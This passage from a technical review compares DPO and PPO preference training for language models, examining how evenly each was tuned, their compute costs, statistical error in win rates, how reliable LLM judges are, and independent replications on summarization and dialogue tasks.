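| PPO: KL setting | Target KL of 3, 6, 9, 12 | β of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | β of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325, 0.05 |
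| PPO: learning rate | Not stated | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| PPO: other settings | Reward normalization, unspecified "further" tuning | Advantage normalization, batch size, moving reference model | Batch sizes, updates per batch, number of passes |
| PPO: passes over the prompts | Until convergence | 5 on dialogue, 16 on code | 1 |

Ivison and colleagues came closest to a balanced search. In pilot experiments on HH and UltraFeedback, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, or nine settings if they tried every combination. The best values were a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Earlier work had recommended both, so DPO also benefited from other people's tuning.

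If the best value lies at the edge of the range searched, the search may have been too narrow. DPO's best β and learning rate were both in the middle of their ranges, although the steps were so large that an untested β, such as 0.03, might have done slightly better. PPO's main β, 0.05, was the highest value the group tried, and scores with the 13B reward model fell as β decreased, so a higher β might have worked better. If either method was under-tuned in this study, it was probably PPO.

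Xu and colleagues searched hyperparameters less evenly. In their β sweep, DPO's dialogue score ranged only from 0.597 to 0.611, a spread of about an eighth of the gap to PPO. PPO's worst score in the sweep, 0.629, was above DPO's best. A poor choice among the β values tested therefore can't explain the dialogue result. But the sweep was narrow. Its lowest β was five times the value that worked best for Ivison and colleagues, and the paper lists only one DPO learning rate.

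On APPS, the default β of 0.1 was the best of PPO's four values and the worst of DPO's three. Using each method's best value would narrow PPO's lead from 3.1 points to 2.5. (The same paper elsewhere gives DPO 12.8 percent instead of 12.0 for what appears to be the same setup, so the differences between β values may only be variation between runs.)

For PPO, Xu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They don't describe doing this for DPO, which they trained for only one pass on code because the training made performance worse. Choosing a checkpoint this way would have mattered most on CodeContest, where DPO started from a model that solved 15.2 percent of the test problems and ended at zero. If the starting model had been a candidate, DPO would probably have stayed near 15 percent, and PPO's lead would have been about 7 points instead of 22.

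Xu and colleagues therefore partly reversed the imbalance of 2023, while Ivison and colleagues mostly removed it.

### Why β and the learning rate need tuning together

A β sweep at a single learning rate changes two things at once, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows. If Δ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is

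−β σ(−βΔ).

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the derivative is −β/2, so with plain gradient descent, halving β also halves the first update. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, which cancels much of this effect unless β is very small.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent and several values of β. A lower β is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference model, and the KL per token did rise from 0.54 at a β of 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002. It fell again at smaller values, where the updates became too weak to move the policy far.

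The DPO loss is also a poor measure for choosing between runs, because it depends only on the product βΔ. In one experiment on UltraFeedback, the second run had twice the β and half the learning rate of the first. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL differed by a factor of about 3 and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 points. Response quality and KL are better measures for comparing DPO runs.

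The effect of tuning varies widely between tasks. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports accuracy between 70.1 and 73.7 percent for β between 0.01 and 0.2, with the best result at 0.1. Lowering the learning rate to a quarter of its best value reduced accuracy by about 3 points. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences on paraphrase detection, where every pair had one correct and one incorrect label.

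In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), by contrast, the model chose its own preference pairs. With a β of 0.1, it solved 5.06 percent of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with a β of 5, reached 13.56 percent, still below supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes the need for a high β to noise in the pairs.

The missing β sweep on CodeContest therefore matters more than the flat one on dialogue. Xu and colleagues report sweeps for the two tasks on which DPO worked reasonably well, but not for CodeContest, where it collapsed. A higher β or a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, though nothing suggests that either would have made DPO outperform PPO.

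A thorough search need not test every combination of settings. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried seven values of β at one learning rate, then four other learning rates with the two best values, which takes 15 runs instead of 35. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tested up to four learning rates for each β, kept the best one and plotted quality against KL. The plot shows whether a method wins only because its policy moved further from the reference model.

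### Equal trials, equal compute or equal expert time

Equal tuning effort can mean equal numbers of trials, equal compute or equal expert time. Trials are the easiest to count. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) lists search ranges that allow 24 combinations for DPO and 15 for PPO, which is fairly even, but 100 for the paper's own method.

More tuning trials raise the best score even when all settings are equally good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 15 trials will be about 0.9 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 1.25 points above it. Choosing settings on separate data keeps this luck out of the reported score. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) does this for both DPO and PPO. It chooses settings and checkpoints by their win rate over the supervised model on held-out prompts, without using the AlpacaEval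 test scores.

Giving both methods the same number of trials still tends to favor DPO, because it has fewer settings to tune. Fifteen trials cover β and the learning rate quite well, but PPO also requires tuning the value model's learning rate, two batch sizes, λ and the number of passes over each batch.

Giving both methods equal compute favors DPO much more. Ivison and colleagues trained PPO with a 13B reward model for three days on a pod of 256 TPU v3 chips, after roughly 10 hours of training the reward model. DPO took nine hours. PPO and its reward model used about 9 to 18 times as much compute as DPO; the range is wide because the group used pods of 128 and 256 chips and doesn't state which size DPO ran on. Even at the lower figure, one PPO run with its reward model used as much compute as the whole grid of nine DPO settings, and four PPO runs sharing a reward model would use as much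 as about 33 DPO runs.

The group's faster PPO setup, with a rollout batch of 512, took 12 hours and averaged 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO. Including the reward model, it took about 22 hours, more than twice DPO's time if the pods were the same size. PPO's lead on UltraFeedback therefore depended on the slower setup. With the same compute, a DPO user could have sampled and labelled new pairs for several rounds of iterative DPO.

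Expert time is the hardest to measure. DPO's inventors ran the 2023 comparison, while three members of Xu and colleagues' team, Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and Yi Wu, had published work on PPO in cooperative games. A count of trials doesn't include this experience. In *Ultra-DPO*, for example, the researchers penalized responses without an end marker and froze the policy for 50 steps while the value model warmed up. Neither change adds a trial, but someone new to PPO might not think of them.

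For someone choosing a method, equal compute is the most useful standard because it reflects the resources they will use. A claim that one algorithm is better needs a similar number of trials for each main setting and the same rule for choosing each method's best configuration. Plotting each method's best validation score against the number of trials also helps show whether the losing method was still improving when the search ended, in which case the comparison is unfinished.

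### Sampling error in the win rates

However well DPO and PPO are tuned, sampling error limits how well a test can tell the resulting policies apart. If two policies are equally good, each verdict that isn't a tie is like a fair coin toss. GPT-4's verdicts included 42 wins for PPO and 30 for DPO. In 72 fair tosses, the expected number of wins for PPO is 36, with a standard deviation of √72/2, or about 4.2, so the probability of a result at least this uneven is about 0.2.

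The table applies this calculation to the other head-to-head results, treating every verdict as independent.

| Comparison | Judge | Wins | Winner's share | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO, 2024 dialogue | GPT-4 | 42 to 30 | 58% | 0.20 |
| PPO and DPO, 2024 dialogue | Humans | 45 to 29 | 61% | 0.08 |
| PPO and iterative DPO, 2024 dialogue | GPT-4 | 36 to 28 | 56% | 0.38 |
| PPO and iterative DPO, 2024 dialogue | Humans | 38 to 33 | 54% | 0.64 |
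| DPO and PPO, 2023 summaries | Humans | 158 to 114 | 58% | 0.009 |

The first and last rows show the same winning share but favor opposite methods. The 2023 result is much stronger evidence because it has nearly four times as many verdicts. If PPO's true share in dialogue were 58 percent, a test with 72 decisive verdicts would reach p < 0.05 only about 25 percent of the time. A test would need about 300 verdicts to reach that threshold 80 percent of the time.

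The p-value of 0.009 is too low, however, because the 272 human judgments from 2023 weren't independent. Most pairs of summaries were judged by two volunteers, who agreed 65 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent expected by chance. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between judgments of the same pair, which raises p to about 0.02. If the two volunteers had always agreed, p would be about 0.06. One person's taste for short summaries could also affect all 25 of that person's judgments.

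Even a very low p-value would show only that people preferred the summaries from one trained DPO policy to those from one trained PPO policy. It would not show whether better tuning would have changed the PPO policy.

The DPO paper doesn't give the number of posts behind its summarization win rates of 61 and 57 percent. If both policies summarized n posts and their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

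√(0.61 × 0.39/n + 0.57 × 0.43/n) ≈ 0.695/√n.

| Posts | Standard error | Two-sided p for a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.4 points | 0.36 |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | 0.01 |

The gap would reach p = 0.05 at about 1,160 posts. Both policies were compared against the same human-written summaries, so their results were probably correlated, which would make the estimate of the difference more precise. With a correlation of 0.3, about 810 posts would be enough.

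Comparing each policy with a third set of responses is also less informative than comparing the two policies directly. Against the preferred responses in the HH dataset, GPT-4 gave PPO 57 wins in 100 and DPO 55. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points if the results are independent, so the 2-point gap is very weak evidence about which policy was better.

### Sampling error in the benchmark averages

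Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead on all five datasets.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

They call PPO's average improvement significant, with p below 0.05 in a paired t-test, but don't specify which scores they paired. Pairing the five averages in the table gives p = 0.04. Replacing PPO's 62.2 on UltraFeedback with the 61.7 from their appendix barely changes p. But pairing the 30 category scores behind the averages raises p to about 0.28, because PPO's advantage varies much more between those scores than between the averages.

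The test on five averages is better for judging whether PPO would win on another preference dataset with the same benchmarks. The 30 scores are more relevant to whether it would win on other abilities, and they give little reason for confidence that it would. On Chatbot Arena, for example, PPO's whole lead came from safety, where it scored 79.4 to DPO's 67.3, and it trailed by an average of 0.9 points in the other five categories.

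Neither test can detect a bias that affects every run, such as better tuning of one method. Each score also comes from a single run, and scores can vary widely between random seeds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.27 points for DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4's instructions in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test allowed only two answers, A or B, yet 28 of the 100 comparisons with DPO ended in a tie. The researchers ran each comparison twice with the order of the responses swapped, and they recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. So GPT-4 changed its preference on 28 percent of the pairs when only the order had changed. With iterative DPO, it did so on 36 percent. (Some of this could be randomness in GPT-4's own sampling.)

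The 2023 comparison instead judged each pair once, in a random order. This cancels out any average preference for the first or second position but leaves the noise. If the 28 inconsistent verdicts had split evenly, PPO's win rate over DPO would have been 56 percent instead of 58. Swapping the order takes twice as many judgments, but it also shows how often the judge's verdict changes between the two orders.

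GPT-4's agreement with people was moderate. In Xu and colleagues' human evaluation, four people judged each pair, and GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict 60 percent of the time for DPO and 61 percent for iterative DPO. If agreement means choosing the same one of three outcomes, chance alone would produce about 35 percent. In the 2023 comparison of DPO's and PPO's summaries, which had almost no ties, GPT-4 agreed with individual volunteers on 67 percent of judgments with the concise prompt and 70 percent with the simple one. It agreed with volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed.

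With the simple prompt, GPT-4 therefore agreed slightly more often with individual people, even though it picked PPO as the overall winner and they picked DPO. A judge can be right about more pairs and still choose the wrong winner if its mistakes mostly favor the same method. A preference for longer responses is a likely cause of such mistakes, because one method may consistently write longer ones. But with about 150 pairs, the standard error of a GPT-4 win rate is about 4 points, so neither DPO's 47 percent with the simple prompt nor its 54 percent with the concise one is clearly different from 50.

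For dialogue, Xu and colleagues reused the 2023 prompt for judging which response is "more helpful." The prompt doesn't mention length or harmlessness, although the HH data covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison may therefore favor longer answers and penalize appropriate refusals. Reporting average lengths, or a win rate adjusted for length, would help show whether this happened.

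A separate reward model, such as the OpenAssistant model that scored the HH responses, scores each response alone, so their order doesn't affect the result. It can also score thousands of responses cheaply. But a larger sample doesn't remove the model's biases, and its scores don't always match other judges' preferences. It scored iterative DPO 0.067 higher than standard DPO, while GPT-4 gave both the same 55% win rate against the dataset's responses.

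Model-based judging also affects the benchmark averages. Five of Ivison and colleagues' 11 benchmarks use a language model or trained classifier to assess responses: TruthfulQA, ToxiGen, XSTest and both versions of AlpacaEval. Together they make up about 44 percent of the overall score.

Which method follows instructions better may even depend on the choice of judge. Across the five datasets, PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. Its lead for the whole instruction-following category was only 0.1 points, so it must have trailed by about 3 points or more on IFEval, which uses no judge model. PPO's leads of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning are easier to trust, because those benchmarks are scored by running the programs or comparing the answers with known solutions.

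## Comparing with independent experiments

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues reran the summarization task on which DPO first beat PPO. Three other groups trained PPO on the same Reddit data in 2024. Two of them also reported win rates for DPO, and both found PPO ahead, by 1 to 14 percentage points. One of these two also compared the methods on dialogue, where PPO did much worse than DPO.

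### Reproducing PPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds at each size. They used one learning rate, 0.000003, for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, and didn't search for a better one. When GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, it chose those of the best 6.9B model nearly 80 percent of the time.

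In the original comparison, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to human-written ones only 57 percent of the time. The gap of more than 20 points is a rough guide, because the judges and base models differ. But GPT-J, the model used in 2023, is nearly as large as the 6.9B Pythia model, which reached the higher score with an untuned learning rate. This makes it more likely that the 2023 PPO policy was weak.

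Part of the high win rate comes from length, because PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's and longer summaries won more often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, PPO still beat the SFT model at every length.

The same code can easily produce a bad baseline at the 1B size, and someone who trained a single 1B policy could have concluded that PPO doesn't work on this task. Two of the 1B runs ended with a KL of about 50 and 85 from the SFT model. Their reward was higher than that of the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. The policies had learned to leave out the spaces between words. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons, while the two larger sizes agreed on 73 and 77 percent.

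The study contains little evidence about how good DPO's summaries are. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models to compare DPO's implicit rewards with those of ordinary reward models, and reported no win rate for the DPO models. They printed a few sample summaries with scores from a 6.9B reward model. In one example, PPO's summary scored 2.87 and DPO's scored 1.35. This measure favors PPO, which was trained to maximize the score of a similar reward model.

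### PPO and DPO on the same summaries

In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO directly on the Reddit data while testing their own method, also called REBEL. The method samples two responses to each prompt and trains the policy so that the change in their log-probabilities predicts the difference in their rewards. It needs no value model or clipping.

They also ran a version of iterative DPO that was close to fully on-policy. For each batch of prompts, the current policy wrote two responses, the reward model picked the better one, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of about 600 posts with human-written summaries of the same posts. The results are averages over three seeds.

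| | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 24.9% | – | 28.2% | – |
| DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, PPO led DPO by 9 points with almost the same KL, so a looser KL penalty can't explain the lead. That explanation remains possible for the original summarization experiment, where the KL of both policies was unknown. Even if we ignore the seeds and treat each result as a single test on 600 posts, PPO's lead is about three standard errors.

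At 2.8 billion parameters, PPO's lead grew to 13.7 points, but DPO had drifted more than twice as far from the SFT model. Despite PPO's lead, the reward model scored the two policies about equally, with 2.40 for DPO and 2.37 for PPO.

Iterative DPO closed half of the gap at the smaller size and about 69 percent of it at the larger one. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, it closed about 63 percent of the gap in reward. PPO still led iterative DPO by 4.5 points at the smaller size and 4.3 at the larger, even though both methods used fresh responses and the same reward model. Sampling error could explain either lead alone, but since PPO led at both sizes, it probably had a small advantage beyond its fresh samples. This may be because iterative DPO uses only which of two responses the reward model scores higher, while PPO also uses the size of the scores.

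Gao and colleagues list win rates of 77.6 percent for PPO and 68.4 percent for DPO at 6.9 billion parameters. These figures aren't comparable, because GPT-4 judged DPO, while the PPO figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as the judge. REBEL's win rate of 78.1 percent, also judged by GPT-4, allows a rough estimate for PPO. If PPO had trailed REBEL by about 3 points, as it did at the smaller sizes, it would have scored about 75 percent and led DPO by almost 7 points.

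### How well the summarization baselines were tuned

PPO was again a baseline, this time for REBEL, the method Gao and colleagues were proposing. DPO was also a baseline, so they had no obvious reason to favor either one. They tried four values of REBEL's main setting, which produced win rates between 55.5 and 70.2 percent. For PPO and DPO, they followed Huang and colleagues' published code and reported no search over settings of their own.

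The borrowed settings probably suited PPO better than DPO. Huang and colleagues had shown that their PPO settings could produce good summaries, but they had chosen DPO's learning rate and batch size to match reward-model training, so that they could compare the accuracy of the two losses. That learning rate was three times the original DPO default and six times the best value Ivison and colleagues found.

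This may have inflated PPO's lead at 2.8 billion parameters. DPO's KL was 64.3, so a lower learning rate or a higher β might have kept the policy closer to the SFT model and produced better summaries. This problem is less likely to affect the 1.4B result, because DPO's KL there was no higher than PPO's.

Results for DPO also vary between studies. Song and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the REBEL team, reported a DPO win rate of 44.4 percent on the same task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Gao and colleagues reported a rate 9.3 points higher. That difference is about two thirds as large as the gap between DPO and PPO at this size. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two groups' DPO results differed by only half a point.

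### A smaller lead on summaries and a heavy defeat in dialogue

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for training language models. They favored REINFORCE, an older algorithm that treats the whole response as a single action, and an extension called RLOO. For each prompt, RLOO samples several responses and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others, so it doesn't need a value model.

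They also tested what they call the vanilla policy gradient, which keeps PPO's value model but removes clipping and sets λ to 1, so that each token's advantage includes the full reward at the end of the response. All the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model within each task. GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with human-written summaries or with the preferred responses in the HH data.

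| | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | HH dialogue, Llama 7B | Average length in tokens, HH with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |

On summaries, PPO led DPO by 1 point, which is less than half the standard error. Both methods did better than in the original comparison, DPO by 5.6 points and PPO by 10.6. The base models and judge prompts differ, but PPO's larger gain is what one would expect if the original PPO run was the weaker of the two.

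This PPO run may not have been very strong either. RLOO scored 10 points higher with the same base model and reward model, so better summaries were possible. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO, 0.000001 and 0.00001, and used the lower one. Huang and colleagues had success with a rate between those two. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three values for RLOO and reported no search for DPO.

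In dialogue, PPO trailed DPO by 9.8 points with Pythia and 29.9 with Llama. Sampling error can't explain either gap, since the standard error is about 2 points. The reward model can't be the main cause, because RLOO used the same one and beat DPO with both models, so something must have gone wrong in the PPO run.

The most visible symptom is the length of PPO's responses, which averaged 16.5 tokens with Llama, roughly one short sentence, while DPO's averaged 104.4. The judge had to choose the more helpful response, and its prompt didn't mention length. Among the reinforcement learning methods in the table, win rates rose steadily with length. But length doesn't fully explain the win rates, because RLOO beat DPO with responses about 40 percent shorter.

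PPO's value of λ is the most likely cause. Replacing PPO with the vanilla policy gradient raised the Llama win rate by 20.3 points. The two methods differ mainly in λ and clipping, and clipping seems to have had little effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average and that removing it didn't reduce the reward. But when they varied λ between 0 and 1, lower values consistently led to lower rewards.

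A λ below 1 could also explain why the responses were so short. Each token incurs its KL penalty immediately, but the reward model's score arrives only at the end. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the value model has learned nothing, so it predicts the same number everywhere. A score that arrives 60 tokens later then has only about 5 percent of its full weight, while the penalty on the current token has all of it. The policy would learn to stop early. A good value model prevents this by predicting the final score in advance. (The paper doesn't list the λ used for the final PPO runs, so this explanation is uncertain.)

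The value model also got little training. The Llama runs made two passes over the prompts in batches of 2,048 responses, or about 100 batches. At two updates per batch, that is roughly 200 updates, whereas Ivison and colleagues needed about 900 at the same learning rate. RLOO worked with the shorter schedule, but it had no value model to train.

Wei and colleagues found that a value model helps most when batches are small, so batches of this size also favor methods without one, such as RLOO.

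In contrast, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on the HH data with Llama 2 7B, using a λ of 1 and a learning rate ten times higher. The two studies suggest that how PPO ranks on dialogue depends heavily on its settings, and that a reinforcement learning method without a value model can beat DPO with less tuning. Logging the average response length is worthwhile when running PPO, because it would have revealed the fall to 16 tokens long before the final evaluation.

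None of these three groups reran the sentiment experiment, so their results don't test the original paper's best-controlled finding, that DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL on movie reviews.

### What model developers chose

Developers of large models have often chosen DPO to train on preference data even when they had the resources to run PPO. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta says it tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. The IFEval result fits the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, where PPO appears to have trailed DPO on IFEval. But Meta didn't publish its PPO settings or scores, so outsiders can't tell how well it tuned PPO.

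The Tülu 3 recipe, also from 2024, uses DPO on preference pairs and then PPO on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of its developers also worked on the Ivison study. This division is sensible given the published results, in which PPO's lead over DPO on general preference data was small for the extra compute it required, and its largest leads came on code with test results as the reward.

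Some later recipes use neither DPO nor PPO. Mistral, for example, trained Magistral with GRPO in 2025. For developers who want reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the practical choice may now be between PPO and simpler methods derived from it.

### Rankings across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) is a controlled study of eight training methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All eight methods used the same code and learning rate. The software includes PPO, but the study didn't test it. The closest substitute is SGRPO, a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

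| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

SGRPO trailed DPO by 1.5 points at the smallest size and led it by 8.9 at the next. According to the study, SGRPO pulled ahead because the 1.5B model solved enough problems on its own to learn from its successes. This resembles the APPS results, where PPO improved larger models but not a 7-billion-parameter one. The study ran SGRPO only at the two smallest sizes, so it can't show whether the lead over DPO continues to grow.

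The study's main claim is that rankings reverse as models grow. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and adjusts for response length, ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. However, much of this reversal comes from how answers are scored. The scores in the table count an answer only if it follows a strict format. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored 10.7 percent under this rule but 62.9 percent when other formats also counted.

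The same problem affects the 7B results. With more flexible scoring, SimPO's accuracy falls by 4.9 points and supervised fine-tuning's rises by 3.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. At this size, the strict test mainly measured which method taught the model to format its answers.

The differences also depended on the task. The 1.5B models were trained on GSM8K problems. On MATH, a set of harder problems, SGRPO led DPO by only 0.1 points, and all the methods tested were within 0.54 points of each other. A large lead for reinforcement learning on its training task is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on other tasks.

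The study also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss, with five seeds each, and found none that was significantly better than the original. It concludes that changes to the loss improve the score by only about 1 point, but the evidence doesn't support such a precise estimate. The best variant scored 4.1 points above DPO without reaching the strict significance threshold required for so many comparisons, so an improvement of several points is still possible.

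A bug in the study kept the seed from reaching the code that orders the training data, so most supposedly independent runs were identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18 percent with all three seeds. After the fix, the runs differed and averaged 49.08 percent. Identical scores across seeds are therefore a reason to check the code before reporting a standard deviation of zero.

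Two benchmarks cover more algorithms. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a 2024 workshop paper, follows up the work by Ahmadian and colleagues by testing 16 algorithms with extensive hyperparameter sweeps. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs, all at a single model size, so its ranking may not hold for much larger or smaller models.

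### How the two methods use bad responses

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2026) ran three independent trials each of DPO and PPO, but its main purpose is to explain what happens when training makes a response less likely. At each of a model's earlier checkpoints, the researchers measured whether the part of the update that makes bad responses less likely moved the model toward or away from the responses it gives when fully trained.

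With DPO, the effect of pushing down rejected responses depended on the prompts and the stage of training. On prompts like those in the training data, it did little to steer the model toward its final responses. On a different set of helpfulness prompts, it moved the model away from its final responses at first and toward them later. With PPO, pushing down bad responses mostly counteracted the push toward good ones throughout training. The researchers suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives.

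This may be one reason fresh samples matter. If that push leads PPO's policy to generate a new kind of response, the reward model scores it and the next update can correct it. Standard DPO never trains on the new response. But the measurements cover only the direction of updates, so they can't show that this difference makes PPO's final responses better.

### The independent results side by side

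The table gives PPO's win rate minus DPO's, in percentage points, with the original summarization result for comparison.

| Study | Model | Task | Who built PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | Reddit summaries | Not stated | −4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | Reddit summaries | The REBEL team, following published code | +9.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Reddit summaries | The REBEL team, following published code | +13.7 |
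| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Reddit summaries | Huang and colleagues | +9.2, but with different judges |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Reddit summaries | The RLOO team | +1.0 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | HH dialogue | The RLOO team | −9.8 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama 7B | HH dialogue | The RLOO team | −29.9 |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Math | No PPO run | Not measured |
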